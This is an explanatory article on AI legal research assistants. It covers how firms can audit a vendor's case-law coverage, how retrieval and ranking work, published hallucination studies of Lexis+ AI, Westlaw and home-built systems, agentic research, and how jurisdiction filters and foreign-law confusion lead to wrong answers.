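According to *Lexis AI vs Westlaw AI*, a summary by the vendor Vaquill of the study by Magesh and colleagues, Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI refused or gave an unsupported answer to more than 60 percent of the questions. Refusal is the right response when the collection doesn't hold the law in question, even though frequent refusals can be irritating. A buyer who marks down every refusal will end up preferring a product that answers anyway.

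An empty search is stronger evidence that no relevant decision exists when the index covers more decisions. In a hypothetical set of 100 research questions, 50 have exactly one relevant decision and 50 have none. If the index holds 60 percent of those decisions and the search finds everything in the index, a lawyer will find 30 decisions and miss 20. The search will come back empty 70 times, including the 20 times when a decision exists, so the chance that an empty search has missed a decision is 20 in 70, or 29 percent. If the index held 98 percent of the decisions, the chance would be 1 in 51, or about 2 percent. Real searches also miss some documents that are in the index, so the chance would be higher in both cases.

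A careful lawyer therefore records in the memo which collection they searched, on what date and with what filters, and writes that the search found no case. Searching a second database helps only if it gets its cases from different sources. In McAlister's First Circuit sample, 253 of the 264 substantive appeals missing from at least one of the three databases were missing from all three. PACER holds the federal decisions, but a user needs a case name or number to find one. A review of the immigration study on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, points out that people search a database to find cases they don't already know about.

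### A coverage audit

A firm can measure the gap for itself by looking up documents that it knows exist.

1. Get the vendor's coverage in writing, by court, document type and dates, as Vaquill's *AI Legal Research* recommends.
2. List real documents from court dockets, agency websites and city records, without using the vendor's product to find them.
3. Divide the list into groups by court, type and year, and pick documents at random within each group.
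4. Look up each one by docket number, party names and a distinctive phrase. A question in ordinary English would test the search as well as the collection.
5. Record whether the full text is there, only a docket entry, or nothing, and whether the assistant can use the document or only the older search box can.

An audit's result can depend on where its list of decisions comes from. All 361 merits decisions that McAlister found on the First Circuit's free opinions page were also in Westlaw, Lexis and Bloomberg Law, so an audit based on that page would have found nothing missing. But the court reported 904 merits decisions, and each service had only 406 of them, or 45 percent. Other official collections are also incomplete. Access to Law, a blog on legal citation, describes a federal trial court whose searchable database omits a significant body of its decisions, especially in prisoner and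 Social Security cases.

Suppose a firm searches the index for a random sample of 60 relevant documents and finds them all. The index could still be incomplete. If 5 percent of the relevant documents were missing, the chance of finding all 60 would be 0.95 to the 60th power, or about 4.6 percent. A larger missing share would make that result even less likely, so the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the missing share is about 5 percent. The "rule of three" approximates this bound by dividing three by the size of a random sample with no failures, which here gives 3/60, or 5 percent.

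If six of the 60 are missing from the index, the best estimate of the missing share is 10 percent. Another sample of 60 would probably give a different number, and the Wilson interval, a standard formula for this uncertainty, gives a plausible range of about 5 to 20 percent. That range is wide, but a single confirmed absence is enough to disprove a claim of complete coverage.

The average can also be misleading if the missing documents are concentrated in one group. Suppose the 60 documents were ten from each of six groups, and all six missing ones were unpublished appellate judgments. The index then lacks about 60 percent of those judgments (with only ten checked, the share could be anywhere from 31 to 83 percent) and may lack nothing from the other groups. The firm should check more unpublished appellate judgments before it does anything else.

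The sample of sources a firm uses to audit an index has to resemble the firm's work. A patent firm and an immigration clinic could audit the same index on the same day and correctly find 0 and 40 percent of their sources missing, respectively. Checking for sixty famous Supreme Court cases would help neither of them. If half of a firm's questions concern city zoning, about half of the sample should be zoning ordinances and rulings, or the firm should weight the results to match.

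When the audit finds a gap, the firm can ask the vendor to fill it. LexisNexis told McAlister that it was happy to add missing cases, and in Michigan it contacted the court and changed its process. Until the vendor fills the gap, lawyers working in the affected area also need to search the court's or agency's own records, even if the assistant's answer looks complete.

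## Tracing how sources are retrieved and turned into an answer

An auditor who has an opinion's docket number can confirm that the opinion is in the index. A lawyer with a question doesn't have that number, so the software has to find the opinion from the words of the question, often among millions of others, and pass the right part of it to the language model. The software can lose a case at any of several steps, and the finished answer may look no different.

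### Splitting, searching and ranking

Before anyone asks a question, the software divides each document into passages, which engineers call chunks. A long opinion may discuss a dozen issues, and a search for one of them works better on a few paragraphs than on the whole opinion. The simplest method cuts after a fixed number of characters, even in mid-sentence. Another cuts at paragraph breaks where it can. Both can separate a sentence from the words that explain it. If one passage ends with "The employer makes the following argument" and the next begins with the argument, the second passage reads like a ruling by the court.

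When the question arrives, many systems run two searches. One looks for its words. A standard scoring formula, BM25, goes through the question word by word and adds this amount to a passage's score for each:

w × f × (k + 1) ÷ (f + k × (1 − b + b × L ÷ A))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, L is the passage's length and A is the average length. Engineers choose k and b, typically about 1.2 and 0.75. The weight w is higher for rarer words. It is the natural logarithm of 1 + (N − n + 0.5) ÷ (n + 0.5), where N is the number of passages in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. If "commute" occurs in 1,000 of a million passages and "employer" in 100,000, their weights are 6.9 and 2.3, so a match on "commute" counts three times as much. Each repetition of a word adds less to the score than the one before. In a passage of average length, ten occurrences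 add slightly less than twice as much as one.

Keyword search is good at names, section numbers and citations, but it will miss an opinion that uses only the phrase "travel to work". The other search compares meanings. A model converts the question and every passage into embeddings, which are lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and its training pushes texts with similar meanings towards similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two lists, a and b, is the cosine of the angle between them:

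cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

To get a · b, the software multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results. Each list's length, |a| or |b|, is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For example, if each list had only two numbers, a question at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96. A passage at (5, 0) would score 15 ÷ 25, or 0.6, and rank lower.

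The software then merges two rankings whose scores are on different scales. One common method ignores the scores, calculates 1 ÷ (60 + rank) for a passage on each list, and adds the results. A passage ranked fifth on both lists gets 0.031, which puts it ahead of one ranked first by keyword and thirtieth by meaning, which gets 0.028. Some systems add a reranker, a slower model that processes the question and a passage together and reorders the best few dozen passages. A reranker can score a passage against the question, whereas an embedding compresses the passage before the question is asked. But it can't recover a passage that neither search placed among those few dozen.

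### Similar wording, different law

These formulas don't measure whether a court has to follow the text. Vendors can add filters for courts and dates, but Magesh and colleagues point out that a passage from the right court and period may still not apply, because its rule depends on a condition that the client's case doesn't meet.

Sometimes a question's wording causes the search to retrieve irrelevant sources. In 2024 tests, Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI received a bar exam question about whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a wrongful death suit after a plane crash. The product retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. The question was about negligence, which a law student would be expected to recognize before looking anything up.

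Lexis+ AI made a similar mistake about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns how a criminal court treats a defendant's mistake of fact when the act was morally wrong. It relied on a source that defined moral turpitude, a term the law uses for other purposes, such as deciding whether a conviction makes someone deportable. The researchers attributed the mistake to retrieval. That seems right, since the product had access to all of LexisNexis' case law, although a better model might have detected that the source defined a different term. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) cautions that these examples come from older versions of the products.

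Similar wording causes the most trouble when a collection contains many near-identical documents. In *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025) measured how often a search returned passages from the wrong document in four collections, which covered general contracts, merger agreements, non-disclosure agreements and mobile app privacy policies. Their standard system cut documents into passages of about 500 characters and ranked them by the cosine similarity of their embeddings to the query's.

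When the search covered 362 documents, more than 95 percent of the passages retrieved for questions about non-disclosure agreements came from the wrong document. At that rate, a model given twenty passages would receive, on average, fewer than one from the agreement the user asked about. The share of searches that failed may be lower than 95 percent, though, because one good passage may be enough.

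One question asked whether Evelozcity's agreement let the other party independently develop similar information. The top result was the heading of an agreement with a different company, ROI Corporation. The clause that answered the question didn't name Evelozcity, and once the software had separated it from the rest of the agreement, nothing in the passage showed which company's agreement it came from.

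To fix this, a language model wrote a summary of about 150 characters for each document, which the software added to the start of every passage from that document before making the embeddings. This took little extra processing and roughly halved the share of retrieved passages that came from the wrong document. In the Evelozcity example, the search now returned the right clause.

Reuter and colleagues also worked with two legal experts on instructions for more detailed summaries, which covered details such as the parties and the definition of confidential information. They were surprised that these summaries did no better overall. For Evelozcity, the search found the right agreement but returned its opening boilerplate, which was no use. The researchers suggest that a dense legal summary may obscure the passage it is attached to. Adding keyword search also reduced the number of results from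 the wrong document, but the passages it returned contained less of the text that answered the question.

The collections contained no court opinions or statutes, and the researchers tested only the search, not the answers a model would write from the results. Opinions vary more than non-disclosure agreements, so the rate for a case law database is probably much lower. The finding applies more directly to a firm that loads thousands of its own contracts into an assistant. Even there, a lawyer who can restrict the search to the Evelozcity file avoids most of the problem.

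### An earlier comparison of search results

Legal search services ranked the same cases very differently long before language models began writing answers from the results. Mart (2017), in *The Algorithm as a Human Artifact*, ran fifty searches in Westlaw, Lexis Advance, Fastcase, Google Scholar, Ravel and Casetext. She limited each search to the published opinions of a particular court or circuit, so all six services searched almost the same documents. Differences in the results would come from the ranking, not from gaps in the index.

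On average, 40 percent of the cases in a service's top ten appeared in no other service's top ten, and only about 7 percent of cases appeared in all six services' top tens. Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *Mysterious Search Algorithms* (2023) reports that around a quarter appeared in just two. The share of relevant results also varied. Mart found that it was 67 percent for Westlaw, 57 percent for Lexis Advance, and about 40 percent for each of the four newer services.

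These figures are out of date: LexisNexis bought Ravel in 2017, Thomson Reuters has since bought Casetext, and every surviving service has changed its search. People using those services could scroll past the tenth case, but a model that receives only the top ten results can't go further unless the software lets it search again.

### Writing the answer and attaching citations

The software next places the chosen passages in the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. These windows have grown enormously, but Magesh and colleagues cite research in which models gave worse answers when they received passages that looked relevant but weren't. Engineers therefore have to balance recall, the share of the relevant material that a search finds, against precision, the share of what it finds that is relevant. Retrieval for the Evelozcity clause had 97 percent precision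 and 50 percent recall, meaning that almost all of the retrieved text was useful but half of the text needed for a full answer was missing.

The model then writes the answer. It can add the number of a supporting passage as it writes, and the software turns that number into a link. Alternatively, the software can look for a source to support each sentence after the model has written it. This second method can make a sentence look better supported than it is, because the model may have based it on training data or a different case.

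Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, the predecessor of Deep Research, added citations after writing its answers. They had asked it about the equity clean-up doctrine, which lets a court already hearing a request for something like an injunction also decide related claims for money. The product stated the rule with a citation, then added an exception without one. The exception's wording appeared in a Missouri case listed below the answer, but the Missouri Supreme Court had overruled that case on this issue. The researchers think the software may have removed the citation because Westlaw had marked the case with a red flag, but left the sentence in place. If so, the reader lost the link that would have shown the exception came from an overruled case.

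That is an inference from the output, because the products showed which documents they had retrieved but not which passages the model had received. Outsiders can therefore only partly trace an error to its source. Two more of the 2024 responses show how much can be traced.

No document could have answered the question about the fictional Judge Wilgarten, but a ranked search still returns a top result, however poor, unless engineers set a minimum score. Lexis+ AI's search should have returned nothing, but it returned *Luther v. Locke*, an unpublished opinion that only one later decision outside the same dispute had cited. The model then made a second error by using the case in its answer and presenting it as notable.

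In the bankruptcy example, Westlaw's product described a nonexistent paragraph in Rule 4007 of the federal bankruptcy rules, which sets deadlines for asking a court to rule that a particular debt survives bankruptcy. According to the product, the paragraph stated that these deadlines are "jurisdictional", meaning roughly that a court has no power to hear a late request. The idea seems to have come from a 1996 bankruptcy court decision in the search results, one that a 2004 Supreme Court ruling had probably made obsolete. Retrieval supplied the outdated case, but the model invented the paragraph when it wrote the answer, by presenting one judge's view as the text of a rule.

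Magesh and colleagues sorted all the hallucinated answers by likely cause, allowing more than one cause for each. Poor retrieval contributed to 47 percent of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers and 20 percent of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 28 percent of Lexis+ AI's and 61 percent of Westlaw's, often when the retrieved documents were good. Rewording a question might therefore have helped Lexis+ AI users more often than Westlaw users, who mostly needed to read the cited case.

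### The August 2026 study

Researchers who build their own system can see every step. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, examined eight such systems, none of them commercial. Each paired one of two search methods, BM25 or the embedding model E5, with one of four language models: GPT-4, GPT-5 and the smaller open models Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral 8x7B. The systems answered 149 questions in English about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 168 in French about Luxembourg's civil code.

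The researchers broke each answer into separate factual claims. They counted a claim as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted it or didn't support it, so an unsupported claim counted even if it was true. An answer failed if it contained one such claim. The researchers then repeated the evaluation with 142 new questions written by an outside legal expert, leaving out the two Mixtral systems.

| Search method and model | GDPR, first set | Civil code, first set | GDPR, new questions | Civil code, new questions |
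|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 20.1% | 8.3% | 22.5% | 33.8% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 36.2% | 22.0% | 18.3% | 25.4% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 30.9% | 15.5% | 18.3% | 9.9% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 20.1% | 9.5% | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| BM25 + Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 45.8% | 42.3% | 40.8% |
| E5 + Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3% | 32.1% | 25.4% | 33.8% |

*Share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim.*

Most of the failed answers contained a single bad claim. Longer answers are more likely to contain one because they make more claims. On the first set of GDPR questions, BM25 with GPT-5 averaged about 18 claims per answer. Only 1.5 percent of its claims were hallucinated, but a fifth of its answers contained at least one hallucinated claim.

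Neither search method was always better. Switching from BM25 to E5 made GPT-5 worse on both halves of the first set, but cut Mixtral's failure rate on the civil code from 41 to 14 percent. Das and colleagues conclude that the ranking of systems held up on the new questions. The gap between GPT-4 and Llama held up, but BM25 with GPT-5, the best system on the first set, did no better than E5 with Llama on the new civil code questions.

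The type of question also mattered. A false-premise question contains a mistake that a good answer has to correct. One asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, which it doesn't, and many systems accepted the premise. The first set had only 13 such questions, too few to show much. Among the new questions, all six systems had more failures on false-premise questions than on general research questions when asked about the GDPR, as did four of the six when asked about the civil code. In the Stanford tests, by contrast, the commercial products did best on false-premise questions.

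The study also divided the first set by the kind of person likely to ask each question: a legal expert, a public official or an ordinary citizen. Das and colleagues found that experts' questions generally led to fewer hallucinations, perhaps because they were more precise, but their figures are mixed. On the civil code, BM25 with Llama failed on 26 percent of experts' questions and 80 percent of citizens'. BM25 with GPT-5 failed on 12 percent of experts' questions and 3 percent of citizens'. Citizens mostly asked for plain facts, such as the age at which a child can consent to data processing, so their questions may have been easier for a strong model.

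A stricter measure, which counts only contradicted claims, should never give a higher rate than the ordinary one, but for BM25 with GPT-5 on the civil code it gives 16.6 percent and the ordinary one gives 8.3 percent. The two measures evidently rest on different sets of judgements, and the researchers leave expert review of those judgements to future work. GPT-5, the newest model in the study, was already a year old when the study appeared. The table is better evidence that results vary with the search method and the questions than of how often a current product fails.

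### What agentic research changes

All eight of those systems searched once and then wrote an answer. In agentic research, the model can look at what it found and search again. Thomson Reuters' version, Deep Research, is the best documented. Dahn (2025), who heads Westlaw's product management, wrote in *Thomson Reuters Is Changing Legal Research Forever* that it plans and reviews its work as well as summarising search results. He listed the tools it can use, including Key Numbers and KeyCite, Westlaw's service for checking whether a case is still good law.

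For the commuting question, an agent might begin with a search that returns a decision by a trial judge in Ohio. It could open the whole opinion to check whether a sentence is the judge's ruling or the employer's argument. If the judge relied on a Sixth Circuit case, the agent could open that too, even if that case never mentions commuting and no search on the original wording would have found it. If a later ruling disagreed, the agent could add a new search to its plan. A citation it couldn't open would suggest a gap in the index.

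Dahn told VentureBeat that Deep Research worked for ten minutes by default, with three- and seven-minute versions available and a twenty-minute one in development. More time generally produced better answers, but with diminishing returns and a risk of "too much noise". ZenML's *Agentic AI for Legal Research* (2025), which summarises an account by the company's engineers, likewise says that each further search may find a crucial precedent or only add irrelevant results. It also reports that the model still can't process very long legal documents whole, and that deciding when to stop is harder than it sounds.

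Repeated searching won't necessarily correct an early misinterpretation of the question. If an agent wrongly treats the plane crash question as one about motions to dismiss, it may spend ten minutes researching motions to dismiss in depth. Thomson Reuters' *What is Deep Research?* describes a research log that lists the questions the system explored and the sources it consulted. A lawyer can spot this kind of mistake faster in the log than in the finished report.

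A tool that retrieves real sources can still misread them. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, the Sixth Circuit criticised a brief prepared with CoCounsel that cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. LLRX infers that the lawyer's office used the tool after Deep Research launched in August 2025, but CoCounsel has many functions, so the case is weak evidence about Deep Research in particular. Dahn also told VentureBeat that picking up the wrong information is a much bigger problem than inventing it, and that no such system would be completely reliable for quite some time.

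According to Ashraf and Colbert (2026), in *CoCounsel Legal, Reimagined. Fewer Steps. Bigger Outcomes*, Thomson Reuters has since made another change, rebuilding CoCounsel Legal with Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, a software kit for building agents. The new version plans each task itself and can draw on customers' documents as well as Westlaw and Practical Law. In March 2026, Ashraf and Colbert expected a US test release soon and a general release later that year.

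The companies have disclosed the outline of their systems more readily than the details that decide which case reaches the model.

| Product | What the company has disclosed | What outsiders have inferred or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI (2024) | It used RAG, put each prompt through at least five "checkpoints" and showed the retrieved documents | Poor retrieval contributed to nearly half of its hallucinated answers |
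| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (2024) | It searched cases, statutes, regulations, headnotes, Key Numbers and KeyCite markers, and showed the retrieved documents | It probably ran on GPT-4, and may have added citations after writing and dropped red-flagged ones |
| Deep Research (from 2025) | It plans, runs repeated searches in parallel, takes account of KeyCite flags and keeps a log | ZenML reports separate agents for cases, statutes and secondary sources |

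A vendor can reveal more than this without disclosing its code. Mart noted that Fastcase let users see the factors in its ranking and change their weights, while LexisNexis named several of its ranking factors, such as how close together the search terms appear and how prominent a case is. A buyer can reasonably ask for the same level of detail about an AI assistant.

### How small risks combine

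Suppose an answer depends on one controlling case. In this invented example, the index has a 97 percent chance of holding the case, the search has a 90 percent chance of retrieving it if it is there, and the model has a 95 percent chance of reading it correctly once it is retrieved. Each step is likely to succeed, but the chance that every step succeeds is 0.97 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 83 percent. If the answer needs three such cases, and success with one doesn't affect success with the others, the chance of getting all three cases right is 0.83 × 0.83 × 0.83, or about 57 percent.

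In practice the three cases are unlikely to be independent. They may share an old-fashioned term that the question doesn't use, or come from a court that the index covers badly. In the extreme case, the tool finds either all three or none. The chance of finding all three then rises to 83 percent, but the chance of missing all three also rises, from about 0.5 percent to 17 percent. This can be more dangerous than independent misses, because a lawyer who has even one of the cases may find the others through its citations.

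Searching again improves only the chance of finding a case that is in the index. If a second search has an independent 90 percent chance of finding the case, the two together find it 99 percent of the time, and the overall chance of success rises from 83 to 91 percent for one case and from 57 to 76 percent for three independent cases. A second search that merely rephrases the first tends to miss the same cases. If it finds only three in ten of those the first one missed, the overall chance for a single case rises only to 86 percent. Following a citation is more useful because it doesn't depend on the wording of the question. However many searches are run, the chance for a single case can't exceed 92 percent (0.97 × 0.95), because the index may lack the case and the model may misread it.

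The extra searches also give the model more to read. If the added material lowered the model's chance of reading the case correctly from 95 to 90 percent, the gain from the successful second search would shrink from eight percentage points to about three. If that chance fell below about 86 percent, a single search would have served the lawyer better.

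## Keeping an answer within the right jurisdiction

Repeated searches don't help if they all cover the wrong courts. If a lawyer with a question about Ohio law forgets that the product is still set to Indiana, the agent will report on Indiana law even if it works for twenty minutes. The jurisdiction setting is often a small menu beside the question box, and products differ in who fills it in.

### Who sets the jurisdiction

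In the simplest design, the user chooses jurisdictions from a list. According to Thomson Reuters' *Skill* page on AI-Assisted Research, a CoCounsel function, the user can select up to three, including a mix of state and federal ones. Selecting more than three switches the search to the whole country, so a lawyer who adds Kentucky to Ohio, Michigan and Tennessee also searches the other 46 states. *CoCounsel Legal*, a listing for the connector that brings Westlaw's Deep Research into Anthropic's Claude, gives the same limit of three US jurisdictions. For other countries, Thomson Reuters' *Use global research* describes a separate CoCounsel menu that may cover more than 20 jurisdictions, from which the user can pick one option at a time. A lawyer comparing English and Australian law therefore has to run two searches and compare the results without the tool.

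Other designs start from the user's question. Harvey fills in a jurisdiction for its LexisNexis source and lets the user change it. Thomson Reuters' *CoCounsel Features*, a page for customers in Singapore, describes an assistant that prompts the user to specify whether the question concerns the United States, Australia or the United Kingdom. Both save time, but the places named in a question are weak evidence of which law governs. For example, "Can an Ohio company enforce this clause against a former employee in Kentucky?" mentions two states, but the contract may specify Delaware law.

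If the user doesn't set a jurisdiction filter, the model has to infer the jurisdiction from the question, and the search may treat "Ohio" as just another word to match. It may then miss Ohio statutes, which usually say "this state", and return an Indiana opinion that names Ohio a dozen times while discussing its approach. Thomson Reuters' *Skill* page on AI Jurisdictional Surveys, its tool for comparing states, tells users to select places in the menu and leave them out of the question, so they would ask "What is the minimum wage?" rather than "What is the minimum wage in each state?" A general chatbot might guess the jurisdiction if given the shorter question, so lawyers who switch between products have to change how they phrase their questions.

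Thomson Reuters also lets users change the jurisdiction in a follow-up question, so it's worth rechecking the jurisdiction before copying the last answer into a memo.

### Hard filters and soft preferences

A hard filter removes every document outside the selected jurisdictions before the search ranks anything. A soft preference keeps those documents but raises the scores of documents from the selected courts.

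Software can favor a jurisdiction by adding a fixed bonus to the relevance score of everything from it, but no single bonus suits every question. Suppose an Indiana opinion scores 0.80 and an Ohio opinion scores 0.72. If the software adds 0.05 to everything from Ohio, the Indiana opinion still ranks first. Adding 0.10 puts the Ohio opinion first, but it would do the same for an Ohio opinion that scored 0.71 and merely used similar words, even if the Indiana opinion were the only one that addressed the legal issue.

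Hard filters fail differently, by removing sources the lawyer needs. On the commuting question, only the Sixth Circuit and the US Supreme Court bind a federal judge in Toledo. If "Ohio" in the menu means only Ohio's courts and legislature, the filter removes all the binding law and leaves state cases that the judge doesn't have to follow. It also removes persuasive cases from elsewhere, which a lawyer must rely on when the governing courts have never decided the question.

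A firm can check whether a state option in the menu includes federal law by selecting it and searching for a well-known US Supreme Court decision. It can check whether the filter is hard by selecting Ohio and asking about an issue that only Indiana has decided. For ordinary work, it is safer to search first with a hard filter that includes federal law, then run a separate nationwide search if the first finds little. Keeping the results separate means that nobody has to rely on the model to label an Indiana case as merely persuasive.

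### A consumer's lawsuit, layer by layer

More than one court system can govern a single lawsuit. Suppose a woman in Sacramento pays a Texas company for an online course and can't get a refund. Her contract specifies Texas law, requires arbitration (a private hearing in place of a court case) and forbids class actions. She sues in the federal court in Sacramento on behalf of thousands of California customers. Federal courts can generally hear large class actions like hers, even under state law, if more than $5 million is at stake and the two sides come from different states.

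Under *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins*, a 1938 Supreme Court decision, the federal judge must apply state law to the contract. If the state's highest court hasn't ruled on a point, the judge predicts how it would rule and normally follows the state's lower appeals courts. A Ninth Circuit opinion interpreting California law also binds the Sacramento judge, but only until California's courts indicate that it was wrong.

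Before any of that, the judge has to decide which state's law applies. The Supreme Court held in *Klaxon v. Stentor* (1941) that a federal court uses the choice-of-law rules of the state in which it sits, so California's rules determine whether the court enforces the Texas clause. California courts usually enforce such clauses, but they can refuse when the chosen law would violate a fundamental policy of California and California has the greater interest in the dispute. A lawyer who reads the contract and sets the filter to Texas will not see the California cases on this question.

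Valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called pre-emption. The California Supreme Court held in *Discover Bank v. Superior Court* (2005) that class-action bans in many consumer contracts were unenforceable. Six years later, in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion*, the US Supreme Court held that the Federal Arbitration Act overrides that rule when the ban is part of an arbitration agreement.

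If the judge sends the woman to arbitration, the company may want her lawsuit dismissed, while she may want it paused so that she can return to court. Federal appeals courts disagreed for years about whether judges could dismiss in this situation, a disagreement lawyers call a circuit split. The Ninth Circuit let them dismiss, and others required a pause. Trial judges follow their own circuit during a split, so a Ninth Circuit filter would have given the right answer. In *Smith v. Spizzirri* (2024), the Supreme Court required a pause whenever a party asks for one, so the same filter would now return the wrong rule.

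| Issue | Governing law | Courts that bind the Sacramento judge | What the search needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the Texas clause count? | California's choice-of-law rules | California Supreme Court | California cases |
| Does the contract entitle her to a refund? | California or Texas law, depending on the first issue | The highest court of that state | That state's cases and consumer statutes |
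| Can the company enforce the class action ban? | State contract law, as limited by the Federal Arbitration Act | US Supreme Court and Ninth Circuit on the Act | The Act, federal cases and California cases |
| Must the judge pause the lawsuit? | Federal Arbitration Act | US Supreme Court and Ninth Circuit | The Act, federal cases and court rules |

A single search for the whole dispute would need to cover California, Texas, the Ninth Circuit and the US Supreme Court. If a product counts those as four selections and allows only three, the search covers the whole country instead. It's better to ask about each issue separately, with its own jurisdiction filter.

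The woman's lawyer might read that California won't enforce the ban on class actions, with a citation to *Discover Bank*. This answer would be wrong but look convincing, because the case is real, comes from California's highest court, and would be summarised correctly. Limiting the search to California's courts would make this mistake more likely, because it would exclude *Concepcion*.

### Confusing one court with another

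Sometimes the search finds the right cases, but the model gets the relationship between the courts wrong. In the 2024 tests by Magesh and colleagues, an answer from Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research included the claim that *Davis v. State* had "reversed" *Millbrook v. United States*. *Davis* is a 2017 decision of the Nebraska Supreme Court, which has no power to reverse *Millbrook*, a 2013 decision of the US Supreme Court. *Davis* doesn't cite *Millbrook* either. The same answer described *Davis* as overruling an older case, *D.M. v. State*, so the model may have extended that relationship to the next case on its list.

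Other errors in the same tests were harder to spot. Westlaw's product correctly described a ruling by a Ninth Circuit panel, but attributed it to the larger group of the court's judges that had overruled the panel on that issue. Lexis+ AI presented the Eleventh Circuit's standard for one kind of claim under the Family and Medical Leave Act as unsettled. It cited the circuit's controlling decision, *Lapham v. Walgreen*, but set it against older rulings from lower courts, which can't outweigh it.

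No jurisdiction filter would have prevented the last two, because all the courts involved belong to the same circuit. The products have changed since 2024, but these examples are a good reason to read the court and date in every citation before reading the summary.

### Cross-jurisdiction infection

Lawyers in smaller countries have a related problem. Models are trained on far more American and English legal writing than Australian, and the three legal systems share a language and much of their vocabulary. A model asked about Australian law may therefore give the American or English rule instead. The Australian law firm Allens calls this "cross-jurisdiction infection".

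Allens tested general chatbots on questions about Australian law. Linklaters' *Australia* (2024), a summary by Allens' English alliance partner, reports that many answers cited British and European authorities or used legal analysis that was wrong for Australia. When asked whether intellectual property rights could stop someone reusing a price index, Claude 2 cited *Navitaire Inc v Jetstar Airways*, a 2022 Australian decision that doesn't exist. The model had apparently altered a well-known English case, *Navitaire v easyJet*, by replacing the British airline with an Australian one and changing the court to match.

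Allens (2025) repeated the test in April 2025 with seven newer set-ups, including GPT-4o with and without web search, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1. Allens asked each model the same 30 questions, covering ten practice areas, three times each, and prompted it to act as an experienced Australian lawyer and apply Australian law. Senior lawyers gave each answer up to five marks for substance, three for citations and two for clarity. An answer with even one fictitious citation got no marks for citations.

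The average mark for substance had risen from 1.92 to 4.3 out of five, but answers still drew on foreign law. One question asked how a court would interpret a patent in light of later advances in gene editing. Allens found that nearly all the answers, from every model, referred to the "doctrine of equivalents", which can extend a patent beyond its literal wording in countries such as the United States but isn't part of Australian law. One GPT-4o answer, produced with web search off, acknowledged this but still introduced the doctrine, with the claim that a Canadian case had influenced Australian courts. Some other answers cited invented Australian cases to support the doctrine.

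Web search didn't reliably keep answers within the right jurisdiction. When asked about a contract problem in Parramatta, a city in New South Wales, Gemini 2.0 relied mostly on a crowd-sourced Canadian guide. The answer's only primary source was an English case from 1962. This happens because the web contains law from many countries, and little in a search engine's ranking favours the law that binds a court in Parramatta.

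Allens reports examples and marks, but not how often the foreign law appeared. It also left out Harvey, CoCounsel and Lexis+ AI, partly because a single prompt might not show what such products can do. A legal assistant with a hard filter for Australia would keep the Canadian guide out of the search results, but the model could still add an American doctrine from its training data, perhaps inaccurately. Much stronger models have replaced all those that Allens tested. Their better knowledge of Australian law should help, but the imbalance in how much has been written about each country's law will remain.

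### Tests outside the United States

Harvey has built a benchmark for this problem but has released little that outsiders can use to judge its product. Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2026) describes BigLaw Bench: Global, a set of tasks for the UK, Australia and Spain that more than two dozen experts helped write. A British task concerns a strategy chief who sells shares before the company announces a failed drug trial. A Spanish task, written in Spanish, requires a memo on competing technology companies that agree to cap salaries. An Australian task is to determine whether a foreign-backed fund needs government approval to buy 20.5 percent of a waste-to-energy project.

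The announcement contains no scores for any of the three countries. It repeats the 90 percent figure for the original BigLaw Bench, which a reader could mistake for the international result. Harvey reports seeing models struggle more in more local settings, so there is no good reason to assume that the 90 percent figure applies to those countries.

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*, measured the precision of the eight home-made systems that pair a language model with either BM25 keyword search or E5. Precision is the share of claims in an answer that an expert-checked reference answer supports. The 317 questions concern European data protection law and Luxembourg's civil code. Six of the eight systems scored higher on the civil code. For example, GPT-4 with BM25 scored 66 percent on the civil code and 54 percent on data protection.

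The results don't show that models handle Luxembourg's law better, because the civil code questions were in French and the others in English, and the two texts also differ in structure. Keyword search found 65 percent of the needed facts in the civil code when paired with Llama and 91 percent when paired with GPT-4, which looks odd because the writing model plays no part in that search. Only three of the questions depended on jurisdiction or date, and each system searched only the text that contained the answer. The benchmark is therefore useful for comparing search methods within one body of law, but it can't show whether a system would mistakenly use another country's law.

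The best-known published test of a commercial product outside the United States is small. In *Law professor gives Lexis+ AI a failing grade*, Perrin, who teaches law in British Columbia, describes trying the Canadian version between August and October 2024. He asked about a subject he knows well, the test for causation in criminal law. The first answer mixed in tort law (civil wrongs such as negligence), cited real but irrelevant cases and got the test wrong. When he asked again in October, the answer kept mostly to criminal law but cited lower courts instead of the Supreme Court of Canada's leading decisions. An earlier answer, to a drafting request, had cited "Section 15.07 of the Canada Legislation", which doesn't exist.

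LexisNexis answered these points in Cameron's *Professor Perrin and Lexis+ AI*. Its product chief, Jeffrey Pfeifer, said a fault in the company's data, since corrected, had caused the product to confuse the nonexistent section with a court rule. He added that drafting a whole motion was never a supported use, and that lawyers with Canadian degrees check the answers full-time. Cameron suggested that an ideal answer would start with the highest court and perhaps add lower court decisions with fuller discussion. That standard seems fair, and the October answer didn't meet it.

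Perrin used only a few prompts, so his test can't give an error rate, and the product has changed a lot since. He didn't report any American or English law in the answers. The failures he found concerned the rank of courts and the branch of law, which LexisNexis's jurisdiction filter would not address.

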